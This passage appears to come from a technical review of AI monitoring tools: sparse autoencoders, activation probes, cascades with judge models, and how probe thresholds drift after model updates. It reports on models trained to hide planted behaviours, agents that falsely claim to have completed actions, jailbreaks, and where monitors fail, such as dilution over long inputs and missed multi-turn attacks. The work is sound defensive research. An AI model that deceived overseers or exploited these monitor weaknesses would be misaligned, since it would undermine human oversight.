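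Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to look for faults in datasets, and again logistic regression could reveal both faults they found, though with more work. One SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar test. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, their majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a punctuation feature led the researchers to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. The SAE still had an advantage on the sentences that CoLA had mislabelled, where the grammar feature was right considerably more often than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels.

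Newer SAE designs have not changed the overall result much. Kantamneni and colleagues found a slight improvement across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, but it could have been due to chance. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a new training objective on 113 labelled tasks and found no gain for classifiers that use only a few features, although this was a pilot on one small model.

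### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs and built Gemma Scope. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the team's attempt to use SAEs for a practical safety task, detecting requests from users who want to do harm. The team expected a classifier based on a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar requests than a linear probe, which can use any accidental pattern in the activations.

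The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. It also made some harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous question contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar test examples came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

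The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. No single SAE feature matched it. Classifiers with five or more features usually scored slightly lower, and they lost more accuracy on unfamiliar data than the linear probe did, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Because the linear probe was already almost perfect, SAEs could at best have equalled it on this test.

Some of the gap came from information that the SAE discards. A linear probe trained on activations reconstructed by a Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.002 lower on familiar test data, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, than a probe trained on the original activations. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on general text, not real conversations with a chatbot. Further training on conversations improved the classifiers but did not close the gap, so a team that adopts a published SAE for a chatbot may need to train it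 further and still get worse results than with a linear probe.

SAEs did help the team clean its data. A feature that responded to question marks separated harmful from harmless examples very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. A probe trained on the uncleaned data could have learned to treat questions as safe. Smith and colleagues point out that the linear probe also benefited from the cleaning, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs. They add that, given more time, simpler methods would plausibly have found the flaw too.

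The team decided to put less effort into improving SAEs, citing failures on this and other practical tasks. It did not conclude that SAEs are useless. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also worked on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent replications.

### Does the test judge SAEs or interpretability?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, not whether SAEs work as intended. Even a perfect SAE, with a clear feature for every concept in the model, might not produce classifiers that generalise better than a linear probe.

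Marks proposed a fairer test in which a person reads the feature descriptions and decides which features the classifier may use. An earlier project had done this with a classifier that guessed people's occupations from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. The researchers removed the gender-related features without needing examples that separated gender from occupation. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

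The DeepMind team replied that it had changed its priorities because of many results, including known faults in SAEs and the small number of convincing successes. If the case for SAEs is practical, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The team also took the gap as a bad sign because it suggested that SAEs had failed to find the right concept.

Marks is probably right that these experiments provide little evidence about how faithfully an SAE represents a model. By the end of the exchange, the DeepMind team was unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe. The reply matters more for an adopting team, because a team that wants to block harmful requests needs the better detector, whatever makes it better. Marks's proposal becomes relevant when a team can't obtain examples that separate the property it wants to detect from a misleading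 one. Another participant doubted that this would happen often if the team put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

### Faults in the features

Work in 2026 found that some standard scores make SAEs look better than they are. In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector take enormous values at certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers they studied lay along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction almost perfectly and score well while it misses much of everything else. If w is the direction's share of the variation, then approximately:

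error on everything else = reported error / (1 − w)

One set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of all variation in the model's activations but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. The reported error therefore understated the error outside that direction by a factor of about 890.

The dominant direction also makes features less reproducible. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs several times on the same data with different random starting values. For GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features with the largest effect on the model's predictions had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A team that studies the most influential features may therefore be studying artifacts of one training run.

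Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards largely fixes this. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But the top features did not become better detectors, as accuracy on four text classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point on average.

The problem affects some published collections much more than others. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the error outside the dominant direction is at most about 5% higher than the reported error, but for Gemma Scope 2 it is typically about twice as high. Qwen Scope's developers removed extreme activations for training. With those activations removed, the error outside the dominant direction is only about 3% higher than the reported error, but on unfiltered activations it is roughly 99 times as high.

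Korznikov and colleagues tested whether common benchmarks can show that an SAE has learned anything meaningful. They trained SAEs with part of the network fixed at random values, or with feature directions that could move only slightly from a random start. These SAEs scored almost as high as fully trained ones on the match between features and their descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on classification with a few features (0.69 against 0.72). Good scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

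In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs recovered 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs mainly found the features that occurred most often. Results on real models may differ, but the pattern is a concern for safety work because dangerous topics are rare in ordinary text.

### Single neurons as a free alternative

Researchers developed SAEs partly because neurons, the units in each layer of a model that compute updates to the activation vector, seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, Goodfire, October 2026) challenges this view. It estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, but calls this a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,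 Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which presents neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe. Critics dispute how far this is true. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active on each token to preserve its predictions. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Needing so many neurons makes it difficult to explain a large model's behaviour completely, but the study doesn't test the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to examine next.

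A detector may need only a few of the model's existing neurons, so there is nothing to train. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by their descriptions and by the texts that activated them. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A team with no labelled data could start with neurons selected this way. Anyone who proposes an SAE for the same purpose now has to show that it outperforms both single neurons and probes.

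### Searching for an unknown problem

All these detection tests require the team to know what it is looking for. A team checking a model for faults that nobody has thought of can't label examples in advance. The theoretical case for SAEs is stronger here because their training needs no labels. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team's experience, Nanda calls SAEs "actually pretty great" at suggesting unexpected explanations but says they do worse than simple methods when the concept is known. The talk gives no measurements for either claim.

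Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, measured this kind of search in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and then trained each version not to admit its behaviour. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version and had up to ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. In that tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside the chat format. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The agent received descriptions of the features in Goodfire's published SAE that were most active on 50 general prompts, so an adopting team could reproduce this set-up fairly closely.

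A skilled person might get more from an SAE than this agent did. Sheshadri and colleagues found that when a tool had produced the right evidence, agents often ignored it or couldn't tell it from noise. Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than faults that arise by accident. Even so, the result is a good reason for a team to try varied prompts before paying for an SAE.

SAEs also have a newer competitor for this task, natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary sentences and another to rebuild the activations from those sentences (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Agents with this tool outperformed baselines on an auditing benchmark. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which developed the method, but the company has released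 trained versions for several open models. Lindsey (December 2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to break models down completely into understandable components and towards immediate safety uses.

### Levels for detection, exploration and data checking

For detecting a known problem, SAE classifiers reach level 3 because Kantamneni and colleagues tested them on labelled data against strong baselines, and the level does not require them to beat those baselines. A team could reach level 4 by building a prototype, but the cap for lack of advantage over a simple baseline would prevent it from going higher unless it showed on its own task that the SAE classifier is better than a linear probe. If the SAE classifier uses the whole text, it must also be better than a probe that does. Goodfire's contrary result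 for Rakuten suggests that this is possible, but a team should not assume it.

Using sparse autoencoders to explore an unfamiliar model also reaches level 3, based on *AuditBench*. The same cap applies as long as varied prompting finds more than they do. Level 5 would require tests on faults that developers did not plant, in models like the one the team uses.

Using an SAE to check a dataset for misleading patterns is at level 2. Both Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues found real flaws this way, but neither group measured how many the method misses. A team whose model has a published SAE can still try this with little effort before training a probe, because the team can confirm any suspected flaw by reading the examples.

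## Tests of probes on data unlike their training data

When Google DeepMind compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a linear probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even on datasets it wasn't trained on. But in live traffic, inputs may be thousands of times longer than in the training data, harm may emerge over several turns, or users may do a different kind of work. Researchers call such differences distribution shifts, and they can cause a probe that does well on familiar data to miss nearly everything it was trained to detect.

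### Data and thresholds in the Gemini experiments

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is hard because security engineers ask similar questions for legitimate reasons. The small training set had 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations that turn malicious over several turns. The validation set, which the team used to choose thresholds, contained only short prompts, while the test set also included multi-turn conversations and very long inputs. The ordinary short prompts were on subjects unrelated to coding in the validation set, but only on coding in the test set.

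The team made long inputs by surrounding short prompts with public code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, the length of several novels. The team discarded long attacks whose requests also appeared in the training data, which left 436 of 2,147. A 3% miss rate on long attacks therefore means at most about 13 misses.

The team set each probe's threshold to minimize weighted error on the validation set. False positives on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, misses 5, and false positives on harmless security questions only 2, because the team considered an occasional refusal there acceptable. In an earlier version of the experiment, where misses had a weight of 1, the design that the team eventually selected flagged 0.21% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 16.71% of short attacks instead of 8.58%. A team with other priorities should set its own weights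 and expect different error rates.

Training starts from random numbers, so different starts produce different probes. The team trained each design from 100 random starts and kept the version with the lowest validation error, which typically lowered the weighted test error by only 0.3 percentage points. Replacing the simplest design with the best one lowered it from 6.4% to 2.5%. A small team should therefore compare designs before spending much time on random starts.

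### Why averaging fails on long inputs

The simplest design was a linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens. It missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks inside long inputs. An invented example shows why. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 6, and every harmless token scores −2. In a prompt with 20 harmful and 20 harmless tokens:

average = (20 × 6 + 20 × (−2)) / 40 = 2, and σ(2) ≈ 0.88

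In an input of 900,000 tokens that contains the same request:

average = (20 × 6 + 899,980 × (−2)) / 900,000 ≈ −1.9998, and σ(−1.9998) ≈ 0.12

An entirely harmless input would average −2, so the request raises the average by less than 0.0002. Ordinary differences between documents are far larger, so no threshold can pick out the harmful document.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but the harmless tokens in a long input can still outweigh a harmful request. If each harmful token in the example had 150 times the weight of a harmless one, the request would have 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 0.3% in the long input. The attention probe in the study missed 87.88% of long attacks.

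A windowed probe averages over a few neighbouring tokens at a time, ten in this study, and takes the highest average as its score. In the example, a window inside the harmful request averages 6 however much text surrounds it. The selected probe combines such windows with learned weights. It missed 8.58% of short attacks and 3.03% of long ones. A maximum-based probe uses the highest-scoring single token rather than a window. The study's version has several sets of learned weights, called heads, and adds up the maximum from each.

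Taking a maximum has a cost, because a longer input offers more chances for a false alarm. Suppose one harmless window in a million exceeds the threshold. A 40-token prompt has 31 windows, so its chance of a false alarm is about 0.003%. An input of 900,000 tokens has almost 900,000 windows, and if they are independent:

chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 59%

Several designs in the study had this problem.

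| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Selected windowed probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
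| Attention probe, switched to maxima after training | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| Maximum-based probe, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Prompted judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The last probe in the table caught every long attack, but it would be useless in a coding product because it also flagged four in five harmless long inputs. Its false-positive rate on short prompts was only 1.12%, so testing it on short prompts alone would not have revealed this problem.

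The selected probe still missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, nearly twice the judge's 13.51%, perhaps because the training set had few examples of them. No detector in the study withstood deliberate evasion.

The Gemini tests may understate how well a linear probe can perform. When Kramár and colleagues repeated some tests on a public model, Gemma 2 9B, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work had 0.944. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. The same settings could explain some of the misses on short attacks in the Gemini tests, but better settings would not prevent dilution in long inputs.

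### Training on long inputs

A team could instead train an attention probe on long inputs. This worked well in the Gemini study, where the probe missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of ordinary long inputs, but training cost 22 times as much as with short inputs. The obstacle is memory, because a model with 4,096 activations per token at one layer, as Qwen3-8B has, would produce about 8 gigabytes for one million-token input. A few hundred examples would fill several terabytes. Google's engineers had to write special software to move the data in and out of their processors.

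The windowed probe, trained only on short inputs, had a slightly higher weighted error (2.64% against 2.38%), but it is the better choice for most teams. They still need some long inputs for testing, but each requires only one pass.

### Cascades

The probe and the judge make different mistakes, so a cascade can do better than either. In the Gemini study, a cascade that passed the probe's uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives two figures for the share of prompts that the lowest-error cascade passed to Flash, 8% and about 3%. If judging every request would double a team's bill, judging 8% of them would add about 8%, assuming the uncertain requests are not longer than the others. Passing more prompts to Flash made the results worse, because Flash gets some prompts wrong that the probe classifies confidently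 and correctly.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The team plotted error against cost for many thresholds on the test data and picked the best points, so the thresholds partly fit that data. The uncertainty ranges of most points also overlap. The share of uncertain prompts also depends on the traffic: a service for security engineers would have many more than a recipe app.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which a light classifier checks every exchange and sends whatever it flags to a more accurate one. The first stage never refuses anything by itself, so it can use a low threshold, since a false alarm only leads to a second check. Together with other improvements, this cut the computing overhead to less than a fifth of the previous system's, with similar robustness. The paper also reports that combining linear probes with separate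 classifiers improved detection. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier found, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. Such a probe suits the first stage, but a much larger classifier would normally do better as the second.

### Locating harm in long agent sessions

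A probe that flags a whole conversation doesn't show when the system should step in. Alfano and colleagues addressed this in November 2026 with the Reflection AI probe for cyber misuse. The probe keeps a running summary of 128 numbers and updates it at every token, so each score can reflect earlier messages. The researchers trained it on 52,387 conversations with a median length of about 18,600 tokens. These contained about a million labelled chunks, each a single request, action or explanation.

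The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, a large language model prompted to act as a judge. The "5%" and "1%" settings are thresholds that flagged at most 5% and 1% of harmless conversations in the validation data.

| | Probe, 5% | Kimi K3, 5% | Probe, 1% | Kimi K3, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.83% | 7.21% | 1.59% | 0.85% |
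| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% | 0.98% | 1.22% |

At the 5% setting, the two detectors recognise harmful conversations almost equally well, but the probe is better at locating the harm. The comparison somewhat favours the probe because the same labelling process produced both the training and the test labels, so the probe could learn that process's particular judgments. The labelling process also used many language model calls per chunk, while Kimi K3 had one.

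The probe's first alert at the 5% setting fell within the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of the 2,828 harmful test conversations. It came later in 795 and earlier in 279, and the probe never alerted in the other 168. A late alert can still stop further help, but an agent may already have deleted a database by then.

The probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless in conversations that also contained harm, compared with 0.80% in entirely harmless conversations. When the researchers read some of the flagged chunks, many appeared to be harmful, so part of the 21.0% probably reflects labelling mistakes rather than false alarms.

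Probes need training labels for each chunk of a conversation to locate harmful requests precisely. The researchers trained pairs of probes that were identical except that one had a label for each chunk and the other had a single label for the whole conversation. They compared the probes using a version of AUROC that counts only false-positive rates up to 10%. In one pair, the probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 at locating harmful requests, while the one trained on conversation labels scored 0.641. Conversation labels were slightly better for recognising harmful conversations (0.958 against 0.947), so a team that only wants to send suspicious conversations to a reviewer can skip labelling chunks.

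The study also measured how well training on artificial conversations carries over to real ones. Performance barely changed when probes were trained with simulated tools and tested with tools that actually ran. But a probe trained only on conversations from the researchers' automated red-teaming system scored 0.698 at locating harm in data from deployment and outside suppliers, while a probe trained on a similar number of chunks from a mixture of sources scored 0.836. Generated conversations can therefore provide much of the training data, but a team also needs examples from its own users.

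The researchers tested the probe against attacks by replaying the 1,282 successful attempts from a record of 15,507 attempts on Beam (8.27%). With the probe at the 5% setting, 0.56% of all the attempts would have succeeded without an alert by the end of the response. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so this result does not show how well the probe would resist someone who adapts to it. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe raised the median time to a complete response from 3.16 seconds to 3.50 seconds with a separate processor, or 3.72 seconds with a shared one.

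### Probes for deception and high-stakes conversations

Other researchers have built probes for properties that are harder to define than a request for malware. Many of these probes have a high AUROC but still miss most cases at a strict threshold. For example, if 2% of harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 98% score below every harmful case, the AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless cases would catch no harmful ones.

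In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, and the test data came from other sources, including real conversations. The best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development data. On the test data, with a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model they compared it with caught 55%. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases, so live traffic would probably be harder.

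They recommend such a probe as the first stage of a cascade, where a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% may be acceptable. A team should be careful about copying their rule for choosing uncertain cases, which passes on the conversations whose scores are closest to the median. This makes sense when half of the test cases are high-stakes. In a service where one request in 10,000 is harmful, the request with the median score is almost certainly harmless, so the rule would send the judge mostly harmless requests. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting clearly improved the probe, which is a more useful finding for a small team.

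Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did similar work on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a single graphics processor. Their best deception probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on data like its training data and 0.72 on unfamiliar data, where it caught 7.5% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. For high-stakes conversations, the best AUROC fell from nearly 1.0 to 0.77, and no probe caught more than 7.3% of cases at the same false-positive rate.

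The deception probe's performance on unfamiliar data depended heavily on how that data differed from the training data. In the training data, the honest and deceptive versions of an example contained the same answer, and only the instructions before it differed. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.97 on a small unfamiliar set built the same way, but this fell to 0.71 on a larger set where the answers themselves differed.

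Earlier probes on 70-billion-parameter models had scored about 0.96 on two of the same test sets, and Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible explanation for the gap. Size is unlikely to be the only cause, because when McKenzie and colleagues varied it, average AUROC rose only from 0.887 with 8 billion parameters to 0.916 with 70 billion. Whatever the cause, a team with a small model may not match results from a large one.

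A third test concerned AI agents that misreport their own work, for example by claiming to have deleted emails when every attempt failed. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded agents based on Google's Gemini models, replayed the transcripts through a small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. A team with only a hosted API could do the same, and the results are useful evidence that a stand-in from another family can work. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 18.9% of the deceptive transcripts when the threshold flagged 1% of neutral turns, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%.

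The first figure is 7 out of only 37 such transcripts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. The false-positive rates also look better than they are, because they apply to single turns and the benchmark's transcripts average 16 turns. If false alarms are independent, a rate of 1% per turn gives a 15% chance of at least one false alarm in an honest transcript of that length, and a rate of 5% gives a 56% chance.

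Deception may also be too varied for one probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single general probe raised AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108, although the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. They advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception they are worried about and build a probe for each. Some studies report too little for a team to choose a threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), for instance, relies mainly on AUROC and leaves error rates at strict thresholds to future work.

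Some shifts in the data reduce probe performance much less. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) used probes to predict when a model would mix up which task belonged to which name in a list. Without retraining, the probes predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models, even when the words, the filler text or its length changed. The task was artificial and much simpler than detecting deception.

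### What a small team can reproduce

McKenzie and colleagues published their code and data, as did Bajwa and Poesio. A team can rerun the smaller experiments on one graphics processor. The comparison of probe designs on Gemma 2 9B also used public data. The test for dilution may be the most valuable experiment to copy, and it needs no special data. A team can insert its own harmful examples into long harmless documents and see whether the probe still flags them. It should then run the probe on the same documents without the insertions to count the false alarms.

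Outsiders cannot repeat the full Gemini experiment, because it used Google's traffic, attacks labelled by its security experts, and a closed model. Alfano and colleagues published instructions for running their probe in vLLM and SGLang, another program for serving models. Other teams lack Reflection AI's million labelled chunks, but they may not need that many. With 10,000 chunks, the running-summary design did no better than a simpler probe that scores each token separately, so a team with little data can reasonably start with the simpler probe.

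### Levels for misuse, high-stakes and deception probes

Probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks reach level 5 at Google and Reflection AI on this evidence, because both companies measured error rates on data from their own services. Google has also used such probes in Gemini, which is a different kind of evidence. A team adopting these probes for an open-weight model on its own servers starts at level 3. It can reach level 4 with a working prototype and level 5 once it has labelled data from its own product. The cap for lack of advantage over a simple baseline should not apply if the team's probe performs nearly as well as a prompted judge, since the probe costs far less to run. The adversary cap of 6 applies until skilled people have tried to evade the team's own probe.

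Long inputs count as a separate task. A probe at level 5 for short messages is rated level 4 for long documents until the team has measured both error rates on documents of that length.

Probes for high-stakes conversations are at level 3. A team could raise that to 5 with a few hundred labelled conversations of its own, but the results so far support using these probes only as the first stage of a cascade. Deception probes are also at level 3, and the cap for representative labelled data will keep most teams at level 4 or below. To label a false report, a team has to compare what the agent told the user with a record of what it did, and few teams have enough confirmed cases to measure a miss rate.

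## Tests of detectors after the underlying model is updated

A probe's weights and threshold are fitted to the activations of one version of a model. A team that installs a new version may well keep the old probe and threshold. The new version computes different activations for the same text, so the probe's scores can change even if users send the same requests. Unfamiliar inputs are a separate problem, since they can defeat a probe even when the model hasn't changed.

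A team's control over when its model changes depends on how it accesses the model. A team that runs open weights on its own servers decides when to install a new version and can test the probe first. If another company hosts the model, that company may switch versions on its own schedule. A team that probes a small second model, as Rakuten did, avoids the problem when only the main model changes.

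### Thresholds after 16 public updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with an updated version and kept the same probe and threshold. They tested 16 public updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters, two of them with two datasets each, for a total of 18 test cases.

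Most updates in the first phase turned a base model, which only continues text, into a version that follows instructions. The share of harmless prompts that the detectors flagged at least doubled in 8 of the 9 cases. The second phase mainly covered updates from one instruction-following version to another, including single steps of the training that produces such models. In that phase, the share at least doubled in 2 of the 9 cases and fell by more than half in 1.

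| Update | Harmless prompts flagged, compared with before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 times | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 times | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, 8B Instruct | 2.3 times | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
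| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, 7B Instruct | 1.0 times | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 times | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

In the largest rise, the false-positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 in the table is higher than the ratio of these two rates because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the data.) For a service with 100,000 harmless requests a day:

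- Before the update: 100,000 × 0.0101 = 1,010 false alarms a day.
- After the update: 100,000 × 0.1512 = 15,120 false alarms a day.

At one minute per flag, review time would grow from about 17 hours a day to 252, or from two full-time reviewers to about 32. A team would quickly notice that increase. The update of Mistral 7B Instruct is more dangerous because the probe caught half as many harmful prompts without obvious signs of failure, and a drop in false alarms can look like an improvement.

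Shire and Kim warn that the difference between the phases may come from the input format instead of the kind of update. Both versions received raw text in the first phase, but the instruction-following models received their usual chat format in the second. The kind of update probably still explains some of the difference, because Shire and Kim also describe an anonymous study from October 2026 in which updates to an already trained chat model moved the threshold less than updates to a base model did.

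Teams that adopt a detector mostly move from one chat release to the next, as in the last four rows of the table. One of those four updates cut false alarms to a small fraction of their previous level, and another slightly more than doubled them, though the Llama update also changed the default text placed before each conversation. Four updates are too few to estimate how often such large changes occur, but they show that a team can't assume its threshold will still work after an update.

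### Why AUROC barely changes

AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in the 18 cases. An invented example illustrates why. Suppose scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for harmful prompts follow the same curve centered on 2. The threshold is 2.33, and an update adds 1.3 to every score.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmless score | 0 | 1.3 |
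| Average harmful score | 2 | 3.3 |
| Harmless prompts at or above 2.33 | 1% | 15% |
| Harmful prompts at or above 2.33 | 37% | 83% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the order of the prompts, so AUROC stays the same. But the threshold stays at 2.33, so many more harmless prompts now reach it. A downward shift of 1.3 would also leave AUROC at 0.92, but the probe would catch only 5% of harmful prompts.

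Real updates also stretch or compress the scores. In the second phase, Shire and Kim used the new average and spread of the harmless scores to predict the change in the false-positive rate. Their prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of 63 tests, compared with 46 when they used the average alone. The probe mostly keeps its ability to separate the two groups after an update, and the main fault is a misplaced threshold.

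### Re-scoring stored harmless prompts

A simple check is to rerun the harmless prompts that set the threshold on the new version and count how many the probe flags. This needs no new labels. Shire and Kim tried it on 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer. The count identified 94% of the combinations in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the others. A rule based on a large fall in AUROC identified 2%. A general statistical test for any change in the scores identified 97% but cleared only 54%, so it would often lead a team to investigate when the false-positive rate hadn't changed that much.

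If the count has changed, the team can set a new threshold at the score that 1% of the stored prompts reach on the new version. In the nine first-phase cases, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. This method requires the team to have kept the prompts themselves, not just their old scores, and the prompts have to resemble the team's current traffic.

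The threshold is also less reliable when fewer prompts are stored. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, it sits near the tenth-highest score, so a few odd prompts can move it. Even if the true rate is exactly 1%, a fresh sample of 1,000 could easily contain 4 to 17 flags. A team with a target of 0.1% needs about 10,000 prompts for the same precision.

Adjusting the threshold until the probe flags the same share of live traffic as before requires no stored prompts, but it is unreliable if the traffic has changed. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, this method raised the threshold, and the probe caught only 20% to 32% of harmful prompts. With the threshold reset on stored harmless prompts, it caught 35% to 72%.

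However, a team needs labelled harmful prompts to find out whether a detector misses more of them after an update, because harmless prompts can only reveal false alarms. After the Mistral base model became an instruct model, resetting the threshold fixed the false alarms, but the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 40% to 35% on one dataset and from 71% to 63% on the other. In the other seven cases, detection stayed close to its old level or improved. With 300 labelled harmful prompts, a fall from 74% to 37% would be unmistakable, but a fall of two or three percentage points could be chance.

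### Fine-tuning and compression

Teams also change models, often by fine-tuning them on their own data or by quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) made such changes to two open models and tested the original probes on them, across 2,520 combinations of model, task, layer, change and training sample. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in about 1% to 3% of tests after quantisation and in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. About one in seven probes had an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable, after fine-tuning, and none did after quantisation.

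Results varied widely with what the probe was meant to detect. Across all the changes, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for probes that detect personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes conversations and 8% for requests the model should refuse. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal data, which may partly explain the 57% figure.

Shire and Kim's own fine-tuning runs lowered AUROC less, by a median of about 0.009, against 0.037 for the most comparable group in Duan's tests. Shire and Kim can't explain the gap, but part of it may come from the choice of layer, since Duan's results cover six layers and theirs come from the layer where the probe worked best. Their runs still moved the threshold, and fine-tuning on safety data moved it much further than fine-tuning on general instructions. The damage was greatest after only 25 training steps,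 so short fine-tunes need testing too.

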